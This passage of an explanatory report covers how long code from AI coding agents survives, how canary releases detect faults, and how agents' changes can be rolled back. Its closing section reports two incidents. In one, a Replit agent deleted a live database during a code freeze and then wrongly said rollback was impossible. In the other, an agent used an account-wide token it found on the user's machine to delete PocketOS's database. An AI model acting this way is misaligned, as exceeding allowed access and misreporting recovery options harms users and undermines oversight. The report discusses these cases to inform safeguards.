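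In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged PRs in 215 AIDev projects until the end of 2025, at least five months for every line. They compared agents' lines only with human lines in the same project. With every PR weighted equally, the hazard ratio for changes to agents' lines relative to human lines was 0.83 (interval 0.75 to 0.93). By the end of the study, commits had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones.

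When they gave every line equal weight instead, the ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference was no longer statistically significant. To show why weighting matters, they describe a hypothetical project with 100 human PRs. One PR adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The share of code that has changed is 91% counted by line but only 1% counted by PR. Both weightings are reasonable, because equal weight for each line describes the code that a project now contains, while equal weight for each PR describes a typical contribution.

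The agents' advantage came mainly from Codex (hazard ratio 0.69) and Copilot (0.75), while Devin (0.95) did not clearly differ from people. The advantage also appeared late, as the hazard ratio for all agents was 1.01 in the first two weeks and 0.65 after 90 days. So the agents' code had no advantage in the early period in which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found many of the fixes.

Timing may explain part of the difference. The median merge date was 18 June 2025 for PRs from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, and 9 April for human PRs. When the researchers compared only PRs from the same project and month, the ratio for these four agents was 0.96, though few months had PRs of both kinds and the estimate is imprecise.

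### What happens when the method changes

These results depend on many decisions that a researcher could reasonably have made differently. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, reexamined the same code and varied nine of these decisions. They treated Devin separately because teams hand it whole tasks, and grouped the other four agents because a developer usually directs them more closely.

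The table shows what changed with each choice and the practice that therefore seems safest. "Copied and generated files" are outside libraries stored with a project's own code, and files that a program writes automatically.

| Choice | What changed | Safer practice |
|---|---|---|
| How to follow a line | Tracking by line number was right about only 36% of the changes it reported | Follow the line itself through moves and renames |
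| Which files to keep | Including copied and generated files raised the share of human lines that changed from 25.0% to 46.5% | Leave these files out |
| What to count | Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 by line, 1.19 by PR and 1.56 by block of added lines | Report more than one unit |
| What counts as a change | Ignoring renames, new values and formatting altered the size of differences but not their direction | Report results with and without such edits |
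| How to label the reason for a change | Keyword rules found different reasons for changes to Devin's code and human code, but language models did not | Check the labels against human ones and try a second method |
| Which code to compare | Devin's code changed sooner in 3 of 22 analyses across projects and in none within projects | Compare code within the same project |
| How to calculate uncertainty | The number of analyses across projects in which Devin's code changed sooner fell from 15 to 3 | Allow for similarities between lines in one project |
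| How long to watch | Requiring eight months of follow-up moved Devin's ratio from 0.90 to 1.70 | Report which PRs this excludes |
| How to identify who made a change | People made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code, or 83.7% if agents named as co-authors count | State the rule used |

The researchers combined the choices that affect survival into 88 analyses, half for Devin and half for the other agents. In each half, 22 analyses compared code across projects and 22 compared it within projects.

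For Devin, the answer depended mostly on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. When they treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 analyses across projects showed that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. That number fell to 9 when they allowed for similarities between lines in the same PR, and to 3 when they allowed for similarities between all lines in the same project (clustering the errors by project).

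An invented example shows why clustering matters. Suppose an agent wrote 1,000 lines in each of four projects, and people wrote 1,000 lines in each of four others. Three of the agent's projects and one of the human projects run a formatting tool that rewrites every line, and the other four leave the code alone. The tool changes 3,000 of the agent's 4,000 lines and 1,000 of the 4,000 human lines.

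The 8,000 lines provide almost no evidence that the agent's code is different, because there were only eight separate decisions, one for each project. If four of the eight projects had adopted the tool at random, a split at least this uneven would happen 49% of the time. A test that treats the lines as independent puts this gap at more than 40 times its standard error, which greatly overstates the evidence.

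The real data have the same problem, because one commit often changes many lines at once. Devin's hazard ratio, counted by line across projects, is 0.90. Treating lines as independent gives an interval of 0.88 to 0.91, so Devin's code seems to last slightly longer than human code. Accounting for clustering widens the interval to 0.43 to 1.89, so Devin's code could be changing at anywhere from less than half the human rate to nearly twice it.

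The researchers also repeated the analyses 500 times with the labels shuffled, so that PRs counted as Devin's or as human at random. At least three "changed sooner" results appeared in 35% of these shuffles, so chance alone could explain the three that remain after clustering.

Devin's ratio also depends heavily on one PR, which added 36,537 lines to pdfme, a tool for making PDF files. This PR accounts for 42% of Devin's lines in the study, and later commits changed only 4.8% of the lines it added. Without that PR, the ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.42, although neither figure is clearly different from 1.

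Within projects, none of the 22 analyses found a difference between Devin's code and human code once standard errors were clustered. This is weak reassurance, because only 31 projects contained both, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about threefold.

The result for the other four agents is more stable. With clustered errors, their code lasted longer than human code in 13 of the 22 analyses across projects and 11 of the 22 within projects. When the labels were shuffled, counts this high appeared less than 1% of the time. Copilot accounts for most of the advantage, so the result is weaker evidence about the other three agents.

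### Similar rates of change, but more bug fixes

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, used a different collection of more recent code, following commits from May 2025 to May 2026 in 182 projects where agents contributed regularly. They compared code within projects and clustered their standard errors, which avoids two of the main problems in the Devin analyses.

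Overall, commits changed agents' lines at about the same rate as human lines (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). But for corrective changes alone, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, the ratio was 1.49 (interval 1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

This agrees with the higher fix rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, and it shows how agents' code can need more repair without changing more often overall. The result depends on identifying bug fixes correctly. Xia and Miller used rules based on file types and commit messages, and a language model for unclear cases. One of them also labeled 100 commits by hand, and those labels closely matched the automatic ones.

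In their re-analysis, Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to the AIDev code and also found no significant overall difference, with a hazard ratio of 0.92. For corrective changes, the ratio was 0.68 when they identified those changes mainly by keywords and 1.37 when they used language models, but neither was statistically significant.

Keywords in a commit message can mislead. One commit was the first to change 128 lines written by Devin, and it only restyled them. Its message begins with "fix:" and says that it updates the code style to repair a failing workflow, so keyword rules count it as a bug fix. Two of the three language models classify it as an improvement to existing code.

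The language models' labels are more believable here, because they matched human labels about as well as two people's labels matched each other. The ratio of 1.37 is also close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. But after correcting for labeling errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about 24% of the commits that changed the code were corrective, whether an agent or a person had written it. Their data therefore don't settle whether bug fixes are more common in agents' code.

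The re-analysis also helps explain a result by Popescu and colleagues, who found that human commits kept all their added lines slightly more often than commits from any of five agents over periods of up to three weeks. Rahman and colleagues made a similar comparison across AIDev projects. After three weeks, 91.7% of human lines were unchanged. The share was lower for Devin (88.6%) and Claude Code (81.8%) but higher for Codex (93.2%) and Copilot (96.1%). When they compared code within the same projects, only Copilot's code differed clearly from human code, and it lasted longer. The kind of project in which people use each agent may explain much of the pattern.

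Xia and Miller also looked at whether repair work builds up as a project accumulates agents' code. When agents had written 10 percentage points more of a project's code, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. The increase was similar for commits made by people, so the extra repair work did not fall only on agents. However, the researchers describe no adjustment for changes over time that affected all projects. The same pattern could appear if bug fixes became more common everywhere over the year while agents' share of the code grew.

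Xia and Miller cite some other evidence of long-term problems, a study by He and colleagues of 807 projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up at first, but the code stayed more complex, analysis tools kept reporting more warnings, and the projects eventually slowed down. The study measured the effect of adopting a tool, so it does not show how often individual merged changes needed repair.

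### Who does the repair work

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, for changes written by agents, the original agent made 69.6% of the verified fixes, people made 27.4%, and other agents made 3.0%. For changes written by people, people made 89.1% of the fixes. The 69.6% figure may not mean that agents mostly clean up after themselves.

But Sawada, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-Generated Code Require Maintenance?*, found that people made about 83% of the commits to files that agents had created. In the re-analysis by Rahman and colleagues, people made a similar share, 87.7%, of the commits that changed agents' lines.

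Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The 69.6% figure covers only verified fixes within 30 days, while the other two cover every kind of later work over several months. The missing human PRs in AIDev probably also raise the agents' share of the fixes. When Rahman and colleagues counted all follow-up PRs within 30 days, agents made 25.5% of those that changed Devin's code and 13.3% of those that changed the other agents' code.

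Some apparent self-repair may also be unfinished work. Half of Devin's changes to its own code came within 2.8 days of the merge. Rahman and colleagues read 20 of these commits and found that 14 continued the original task or were the next step in a series of similar PRs. Copilot changed its own code after a median of 42 days, and 14 of the 20 Copilot commits they read were later maintenance.

Even if an agent writes the fix, a person may still have to notice the fault, describe it and review the result. Counting who wrote the commits leaves out that effort.

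### What reviewers can predict at the merge

Reviewers could check changes more carefully if they knew which ones would later need repair, but the signals found so far are weak. The strongest is the number of commits in a PR, which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues linked to later fixes. In the same comparison, PRs with ten times as many review comments and other review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. The time a PR spent under review had no clear effect.

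Even the odds ratio of 6.1 for commits leaves a lot of uncertainty about whether any one PR will need a fix. If a PR with few commits has a 3% chance of needing a fix within the month, a similar PR with ten times as many commits has a chance of about 16%. If reviewers singled out such PRs, about five in six would still need no fix in that time.

Rahman and colleagues tried to predict whether any later commit would touch a file that an agent had changed. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a file that later changes above one that does not, so guessing would score 0.50. A model based on the words in the code scored 0.70. A much simpler model, based only on the file's size and how often it had changed in the previous three months, scored 0.78.

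This is of limited use to a reviewer because about 80% of the files changed anyway, and many of those changes had nothing to do with faults. The simple model mostly identifies large, busy files. Predictions of when a file would change (within a day, a week, a month or later) were only slightly better than chance.

To find project-level warning signs, Xia and Miller calculated a separate hazard ratio for agents' code in each of 177 projects and compared it with six features of the project. Only the share of PRs merged without review had a statistically significant link to the hazard ratio. Each additional 10 percentage points went with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. But all six features together explained only 6% of the variation between projects, and projects that skip review may differ in other ways that matter more.

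A company can still use these signals to set the weights in a risk-weighted audit.

### What the studies support together

Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Xia and Miller found that agents' code as a whole changes sooner than human code in the same projects, so the evidence does not support the idea that developers quickly throw it away. The evidence is also too limited to rank the agents, because Devin's results change with the method and the samples for Cursor and Claude Code are small.

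More likely than not, agents' changes needed somewhat more bug fixing than people's. Two research groups found an excess of roughly 50% to 60%, using different projects and definitions of a fix. But the lower ends of both confidence intervals are close to no difference, and the re-analysis was inconclusive. The excess could be much smaller, and it may not apply to newer models or to private companies.

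The billing company merges 2,000 agent changes a month. At the rates reported by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, these would need about 74 fixes within 30 days, compared with about 47 for the same number of human changes. Given the uncertainty in the odds ratio, the agent changes could need from about 5 to about 60 more fixes than the human ones.

The number of changes may matter as much as the fault rate. If the company's employees would have merged only 1,000 changes without agents, they would have needed about 23 fixes. Doubling the number of changes at the human fault rate adds about 23 more, and the agents' higher rate adds 27. If agents became as reliable as people, the company would still have twice as many repairs to make as it would without them.

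All these figures count repairs, so they leave out faults that nobody has found. People may examine agents' code less closely than their own after the merge, which would make its repair rate look better than it should. Auditing both agent and human changes would help show whether this is happening.

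## What can a canary or staged rollout detect?

The repairs in those studies all came after a faulty change had been merged. A company that runs its own software can still stop such a change before full deployment by giving the new version to a few users and watching what happens. Operators did this long before coding agents existed. This method catches many faults, provided that they appear quickly, affect enough requests and show up in something the operators measure.

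### How a canary works

*Introducing Kayenta*, by Kaul and Phillips, describes the usual way to run a canary. Operators send a small share of live traffic, perhaps 1%, to servers running the new version (the canary) and start new servers running the old version (the baseline). Kayenta, a free tool that Google and Netflix released in 2018, collects the same measurements from both groups, such as failed requests and response times, and compares them after a set time. If the canary does as well as the baseline, the operators widen the release, and otherwise they withdraw it.

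The baseline servers have to be new because a server that has just started behaves differently from one that has run for weeks. For example, a new server has not yet stored the data users request most often. If operators compared a new canary with old servers, they could mistake this difference for an effect of the change.

Operators also have to measure the two groups separately. In an example from *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on running online services, a new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests. The error rate for the whole service is only 1%, which operators could mistake for ordinary errors.

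Google advises using at most perhaps a dozen measures, starting with those that best reflect what users notice. More measures bring more false alarms. If a harmless release has a 5% chance of failing any given measure, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one of 12 independent measures.

Kayenta, which works with the release software Spinnaker, reduces this problem by combining the measures into a score. Spinnaker's documentation page *How canary judgment works* defines the score as the share of measures that pass, so nine out of ten gives 90%. Depending on the settings, a high score lets the release continue, a middling one sends the decision to a person, and a low one triggers a rollback. But a release with a serious fault that shows in only one of ten measures also scores 90%, so operators need to give the most important measures extra weight.

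### Four ways to release gradually

People often call any gradual release a canary, but the methods differ in who receives the new version's output.

| Method | Who receives the new version's output | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nobody, because the new version works on copies of real requests | Comparing outputs without exposing users | Copied requests can still have real effects |
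| Canary release | A small group for a limited time | Comparing the new version with the old | Rare and late faults may not appear |
| Percentage rollout | A growing share of users, such as 1%, 10%, 50% and then all | Limiting the damage at each step | Without a check between steps, it only slows the spread |
| Feature flag | Anyone for whom operators switch the feature on | Turning off one feature without a new release | Nobody may have tested every combination of flags |

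The billing company could use all four by running its new rounding code in shadow for a day, turning it on by flag for 1% of customers as a canary, and then raising the percentage in steps. The shadow run would show that some totals differ by a cent, but the ticket asked for different rounding, so whoever compared the outputs would probably approve the differences.

Shadow running needs particular care in a billing system. Google warns that artificial test requests could make such a system charge real credit cards. Copied requests could do the same unless engineers disconnect the payment step, in which case the shadow run can't test that step.

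### How much traffic a comparison needs

Suppose that 0.1% of requests fail under the old version, and the operators want to know whether the new one is worse. They usually accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of a chosen size (80% power). If p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ is the rate they want to detect, each group needs about n requests:

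n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the formula gives:

n = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

Smaller rises need far more traffic because the difference is squared in the denominator. The table shows the waiting time for a small company, whose canary and baseline each receive 10,000 requests a day, and for a large company, where each receives 10 million a day.

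| Rise in error rate | Requests per group | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 1,060 | 2.5 hours | 9 seconds |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 2.4 days | 3.4 minutes |
| 0.1% to 0.11% | 1.65 million | 165 days | 4 hours |

These times are optimistic because the formula treats every request as independent evidence. If most of the 23,500 requests come from a few customers, they provide much less evidence about other customers. Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at night may miss them, however many requests it handles.

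Operators who check results repeatedly to catch a bad release early, and stop at the first significant difference, raise more false alarms. Ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level give a harmless release about a 19% chance of failing. Sequential tests, which *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) applies to software releases, set a stricter threshold so that operators can check at any time without this increase in false alarms. Operators can then stop a badly broken release early, but they still need a lot of traffic to detect a small rise in errors.

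### Faults that a canary cannot see

Some faults are so rare that they may never occur during the canary. If a fault strikes one request in a million, the chance that it appears at all among 100,000 canary requests is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Operators would need about 3 million requests for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million requests. The fault would stand out if it crashed a whole server, but they might not notice it if it failed a single request, because an ordinary error rate of 0.1% would produce about 3,000 other failures.

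Other faults become visible only when a particular event occurs, however much traffic the canary handles. The invented rounding change went live on the 3rd, so a one-day canary would have ended on the 4th, 27 days before the month-end close. The new code would have produced that day's invoices without raising errors or slowing down, and including ten times as many customers would only have produced more invoices with one-cent gaps.

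Google says that a canary for batch work should last at least as long as one unit of work, which is a month for the month-end close. A month-long canary on 5% of customers would have reduced the number of wrong invoices, but it would not have protected the close, because the closing program stops at any gap between the totals. It would be better to shorten the unit of work by running a trial close every night on a copy of that day's invoices. That would have exposed the rounding fault within a day or so, without anyone having to guess that the change affected the closing program.

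Comparing a canary with the baseline can also miss a fault or make a faulty change look better than the old version. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, describes both problems at CloudKitchens, which processes food orders. If a change accidentally deletes one of a service's functions, the canary has no figures for that function to compare with the baseline. In other cases, a change altered the format of shared data in a way that only the new version could read, so the canary had fewer errors than the old servers even though the change was causing an outage. CloudKitchens now also tracks whole operations across its services.

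The choice of measure matters just as much in an example from LeadDev's *AI coding made us faster. Why did incidents increase?* (2026). An AI assistant changed a payment service so that it put an identifying token in the wrong part of each request. The service then stopped delivering payments but reported no visible errors. LeadDev argues that a canary watching error rates would have caught this within minutes. But from the description, there may have been no errors to count, in which case the canary would have needed to measure how many payments arrived.

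### Testing a new version of the agent

When a canary tests code that an agent wrote, each user request is a trial. A company also needs a canary when it changes the agent itself, for example by moving to a newer model or rewriting its instructions. Each trial is then a whole task, and the company measures how the agent behaves.

In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), developers send 1–5% of traffic to a new version of a support agent and monitor customer satisfaction, errors and how often the agent passes a conversation to a person. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests withdrawing a version if its pattern of tool use becomes abnormal. AWS's *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* recommends automatic rollback when quality falls below a threshold. It also advises teams to trigger a rollback deliberately beforehand,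 since an unpracticed procedure may fail when they need it.

How much freedom operators should give a new version depends on what it can do. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that splitting traffic between the old and new versions may be enough for an agent that only summarizes text. If the agent changes records, operators may need to run the new version in shadow or approve its actions, because restoring the old version does not undo those changes. They should also prevent the new version from modifying itself during the canary, so that they test the same version throughout.

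*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes a shadow stage for upgrades to AI components, in which operators compare the old and new versions' outputs before activating the new one. This comparison is harder for an agent that works in many steps. If the shadow agent asks a customer a different question from the live agent, the customer never answers it, and the rest of the real conversation no longer matches what the shadow agent said. From then on, developers have to simulate the customer's replies.

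People's requests may also change during the comparison. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that a canary then compares the versions on shifting data. Running both versions at the same time keeps the comparison fair, but the winner may still do worse on next month's requests.

For a coding agent, the most important results arrive late. Suppose the billing company splits its 2,000 monthly changes equally between two versions of its agent and wants to detect a rise from 3.7% to 5% in the share of changes that need a fix within 30 days. By the formula above, it needs about 3,900 changes from each version. Collecting them takes almost four months, plus another month to wait for the last fixes, and by then the company may want to replace the new version too. A canary can quickly detect that a coding agent has begun to fail its tasks or misuse its tools, but it can't quickly detect a small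 increase in latent defects.

### What operators have measured

The best-documented systems predate coding agents. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an internal Google service that evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The service needed at least five minutes of data and failed a release if any check failed, apart from failures it had learned to expect. Davidovič and Beyer estimate that it had probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they report noticeably more outage investigations in groups that did not use it. They acknowledge that prevented outages are hard to measure, and the groups may also have differed in other ways.

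The service learned what was normal from past releases, so if engineers kept retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually classed the bad behavior as normal and stopped flagging it. A company that lets an agent retry failed releases automatically would run the same risk.

*Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that Waze, a navigation company owned by Google, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

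Microsoft published the most detailed figures in *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which describes a system of the same name that monitored rollouts in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of the clusters (groups of machines) received more than one on the same day. So when machines began to fail, Gandalf had to identify which rollout was responsible.

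For each type of fault, Gandalf compares the rollouts that reached the same machines shortly before it. Faults within an hour of a rollout count most heavily against it, while similar faults from before the rollout count in its favor. Gandalf also checks whether the machines with the fault are mostly those that received the rollout. It then decides whether the damage is serious enough to stop the release.

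One part of Gandalf analyzes data from the hour before and the hour after each rollout and produces a decision in about five minutes. A slower part analyzes 30 days of data and takes about three hours. In one case, machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours after an update to a network component, because old firmware conflicted with a new driver. Gandalf linked the crashes to the right update even though other rollouts were under way.

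Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that trigger an alarm. Li and colleagues report 155 critical failures caught, with 92.4% precision and 100% recall, for software on servers that host customers' virtual machines. They use "100% recall" to mean that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, which is a weaker claim than catching every fault.

The Gandalf paper reports 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall over more than 1,200 regional rollouts of the services that manage the cloud. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real faults, which is a recall of 94.9% by the usual definition. The 99.8% figure is close to the share of approved rollouts that had no known problem. That share is high partly because most rollouts are harmless.

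Gandalf could also attribute a failure to the wrong rollout. One faulty update deleted a folder without causing immediate trouble. When a later update needed the folder and failed, Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update. The rounding change, which causes no failure for four weeks, would be hard to identify as the source for the same reason.

A correct alarm helps only if people act on it. One Azure team dismissed an alarm as unrelated to its update and continued the rollout. Gandalf raised the same alarm at the next stage, and the team then found a real fault. Google's engineers also sometimes ignored a failed canary and released broken software.

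More recently, Dauginis and Chen reported that canaries at CloudKitchens blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. The number caught rose 82% from the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases rose 28%. They attribute the improvement to better checks, though a higher share of faulty releases could also have contributed. The figures do not separate AI-written from human-written code, and Dauginis and Chen had not yet seen code quality fall as AI use grew.

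LeadDev makes the bolder claim that teams already using canaries and tests of the connections between services tended to have fewer failed changes after adopting AI. The article offers no data for this, and such teams were probably more careful in other ways.

### When changes arrive faster than canaries finish

The billing company merges 2,000 changes a month, or one every 22 minutes. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because simultaneous canaries are hard to track and can contaminate each other's signals. If each canary takes an hour, the company can test 720 changes in a 30-day month, and its queue grows by 1,280 changes each month.

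With 20-minute canaries, the company could barely keep up, and changes that arrived at random would still wait about two hours on average. But a canary that receives 10,000 requests a day handles only about 140 of them in 20 minutes. With that few requests and an ordinary error rate of 0.1%, it can reliably detect a faulty version only if that version fails at least about 6% of its requests.

Running canaries at the same time shortens the queue but makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose one change makes 2% of requests fail and another is harmless. If both canaries use the same servers, both changes look faulty. If the faulty change's canary servers serve as the baseline for a third change, a real fault in that third change could look normal.

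Assigning users to the two canaries independently and at random removes this bias, because the second canary and its baseline then contain the same proportion of users with the first change. However, some faults appear only when two changes run together. Two independent 10% groups overlap on only 1% of the traffic, so such a fault has few chances to appear.

Isolation avoids the overlap by giving each change its own users. If each canary and each baseline takes 10% of the traffic, the company can test five changes at once, or 3,600 a month with one-hour canaries. But no user gets two of the changes being tested, so the canaries cannot reveal faults that occur only when changes are combined. Companies with many separate services can run more canaries at once, though those services may still share a database or network.

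Batching means testing several changes as one release. With batches of 20, the company needs only 100 canaries a month and can run each one for about seven hours. But if each change has a 1% chance of failing its canary, about 18% of batches will fail, and each failure will delay up to 19 sound changes. To find the faulty one, engineers can repeatedly test half of the remaining changes, which takes another four or five canaries.

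Feature flags can make a failed batch easier to handle. *Google SRE工作手册* (Beyer, Murphy and colleagues, 2020), the Chinese edition of Google's workbook, recommends using them to turn on a release's features one by one and disable only those that cause problems. This works for a new invoice layout but is harder for a change to a shared library that the whole program uses.

The company can also sort changes into risk tiers and reserve long canaries for the riskiest. If it tests only the 200 changes a month known to affect invoices or payments, each can run alone for 3.6 hours. The other 1,800 get little or no testing on live traffic, including any that affect payments in ways nobody recognized. The rounding change would be in the high-risk tier but would still pass its canary, so the company would also need the nightly trial close.

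## When can an agent's work still be undone?

When a canary fails, operators withdraw the new version and the old one handles the next request, but whatever the new version has already done stays in place. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of companies in which 79% of respondents had reversed an action by an agent, so the need is apparently common. People use "rollback" for both withdrawing a version and reversing an agent's actions, but how much they can undo depends on whether the agent changed code, stored data or something outside the company's systems.

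### Code, stored data and the outside world

The billing company's engineers trace the failed month-end close to the rounding change on the 31st. They start with the code, because a revert takes only minutes to write and deploy. After that, new invoices again round the tax once and match the closing program's calculations. The revert also brings back the problem reported in the original ticket, that the printed lines don't add up to the printed total, so the engineers still need a better fix.

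The revert leaves the ledger unchanged, including every invoice issued since the 4th. Restoring the database to its state on the 3rd would remove the wrong totals, but also four weeks of genuine payments and new customers. The engineers therefore recalculate each invoice and add correcting entries. The earlier invoice with three lines, each with 1.234 euros of tax, came out a cent too low, so its entry adds a cent. On an invoice with three lines of 1.236 euros, the software charged 3.72 euros in tax instead of 3.71, so the entry subtracts a cent.

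Many agents keep notes between tasks, so the agent may also have stored the fault there. If it has noted that the company rounds tax line by line, it could reintroduce the fault the next time it edits the file. Someone has to find and correct that note and any summaries the agent has made from it.

The invoices themselves are already with the customers, so the company can only take compensating actions. It can send a one-cent credit note to a customer who paid too much, and bill the missing cent or write it off for one who paid too little. Neither puts things back as they were, because the customer now has two documents instead of one and may already have used the first in a tax return. Compensating actions can also go wrong. If the program that sends the credit notes stops halfway and someone restarts it from the beginning, some customers get two.

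### Why undoing gets harder with time

On the evening of the 3rd, the engineers could have reverted the change without thinking about much else. By the 31st, the agents have merged about 1,800 further changes, and some of them may depend on the new rounding. Suppose each later change has a 0.1% chance of doing so. After one day and about 65 changes, the chance that nothing depends on the rounding is still 94%. After 1,800 changes it is:

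0.999¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 17%

Version control tools warn engineers when a revert conflicts with later edits to the same lines, but not when code elsewhere relies on the change being reverted. For example, after one agent changes invoices to round tax on each line, another might add an export that sends the rounded amounts to customers' accounting systems. Reverting the first change would produce no warning, but the exported figures would stop matching the invoices. For an old fault, a follow-up fix is therefore often safer than a revert.

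Changing the format in which programs store or exchange data can also prevent a rollback. Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* names such changes as the most common reason its teams cannot roll back. If a new version starts compressing the files it saves, for example, the old version can't read them. Even changing a single number can make a rollback unsafe. In another of Amazon's examples, two servers signal each other every five seconds to show that they are running, and a new version raises the interval to ten. Servers with the old version close the connection if they receive no signal within five seconds, so the service can fail during either the deployment or the rollback. Amazon warns that people seldom spot such problems by reading the code.

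Backups expire as well. Replit is a platform where people build software with an agent. Its help page *Data recovery* promises up to 7 days of history for a live database on the cheaper plan and up to 28 days on the more expensive ones. The rounding fault takes 28 days to surface. By then, the last copy of the database from before the fault would have expired three weeks earlier on the cheaper plan and would be about to expire on the others. Replit also warns that restoring a database doesn't restore the code, or vice versa, so users have to return both to the same moment themselves.

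Hermes, a general-purpose agent that Wu and colleagues examined, keeps even less. By default, it stores at most 20 earlier versions of a project's files and leaves out any file larger than 10 megabytes. A busy agent could use up 20 versions in a day.

### Changing a data format in two steps

Developers can keep a release reversible if they plan for it beforehand. Amazon does this by splitting a change of data format into two deployments. In its example, a service runs on many servers, and its developers want to switch its stored data from XML to JSON. If they switched in one step, the first servers to receive the new version would write JSON that the others could not read.

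Instead, the developers first deploy a version that reads both formats but still writes XML. Amazon calls this phase Prepare. They start the second phase, Activate, only when every server has that version. The servers then begin to write JSON.

| Version | Reads | Writes | Can operators return to the version before it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | XML | XML | – |
| Prepare | XML and JSON | XML | Yes, because no JSON exists yet |
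| Activate | XML and JSON | JSON | Yes, because the Prepare version can read JSON |

Operators can safely reverse either step on its own, but not both, because the original version is unusable once the servers have written some JSON. Amazon therefore waits between the phases, usually for a few days, until its engineers are confident they won't need the original. They also check that every server has received the Prepare version, since many deployment tools report success when only a minimum number have. After the switch, the software must still be able to read XML until someone has rewritten all the old data.

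A wait of a few days would have been too short for the rounding fault. If the billing company had changed its invoice format mid-month and completed both phases by the 20th, it could not have gone back on the 31st to the software it ran on the 2nd. Agents make this more likely, because one that merges a change every 22 minutes could finish both phases in an afternoon unless the company enforces a delay.

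Rollbacks also need testing. Willison (2022) quotes a warning from a paper on DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, that developers often don't test rollbacks and that the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the upgrade. The DynamoDB team now deliberately rolls its software back and reruns its tests before every deployment.

In Amazon's general form of this test, engineers install the new version on about half of the test servers, then on all of them, and then return to the old version. Each stage lasts long enough for every scheduled job to run at least once. At the billing company, those jobs would include the month-end close, so this test could serve the same purpose as a nightly trial close if the test invoices had several lines.

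### Two deleted databases

A deletion seems like the hardest kind of damage to undo, but in two well-known cases the owners got their data back.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had backups and that users could restore a whole project with one click (The Stack, 2025).

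The agent's answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion if Lemkin had accepted it and started over. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. An agent's account of what it can undo is only generated text, so the company that runs the database is a better source.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and reports a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's machine. The token covered the whole Railway account, and the agent used it to order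 the deletion directly. Users who delete a database on Railway's website have 48 hours to cancel before the deletion takes effect, but the agent's direct request had no such delay.

After an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, the company's founder first heard that Railway could recover neither the database nor its backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as apparently complete. Computing reports that the deletion also wiped the backups, but Abdelwahab explains that they only looked unavailable to the user and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters. Those copies probably made the recovery possible, though Abdelwahab does not confirm this.

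Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions by either route, and delays the deletion of backups. The delays protect against losses that someone notices within two days, as anyone would if a whole database disappeared. If an agent deleted a few hundred old invoices, the company might not miss them until an audit, long after the 48 hours had passed.

Both companies recovered because the owner noticed at once and a copy existed that the agent could not delete. Two cases that made the news can't show how often that happens.

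### Restoring an agent partway through a task

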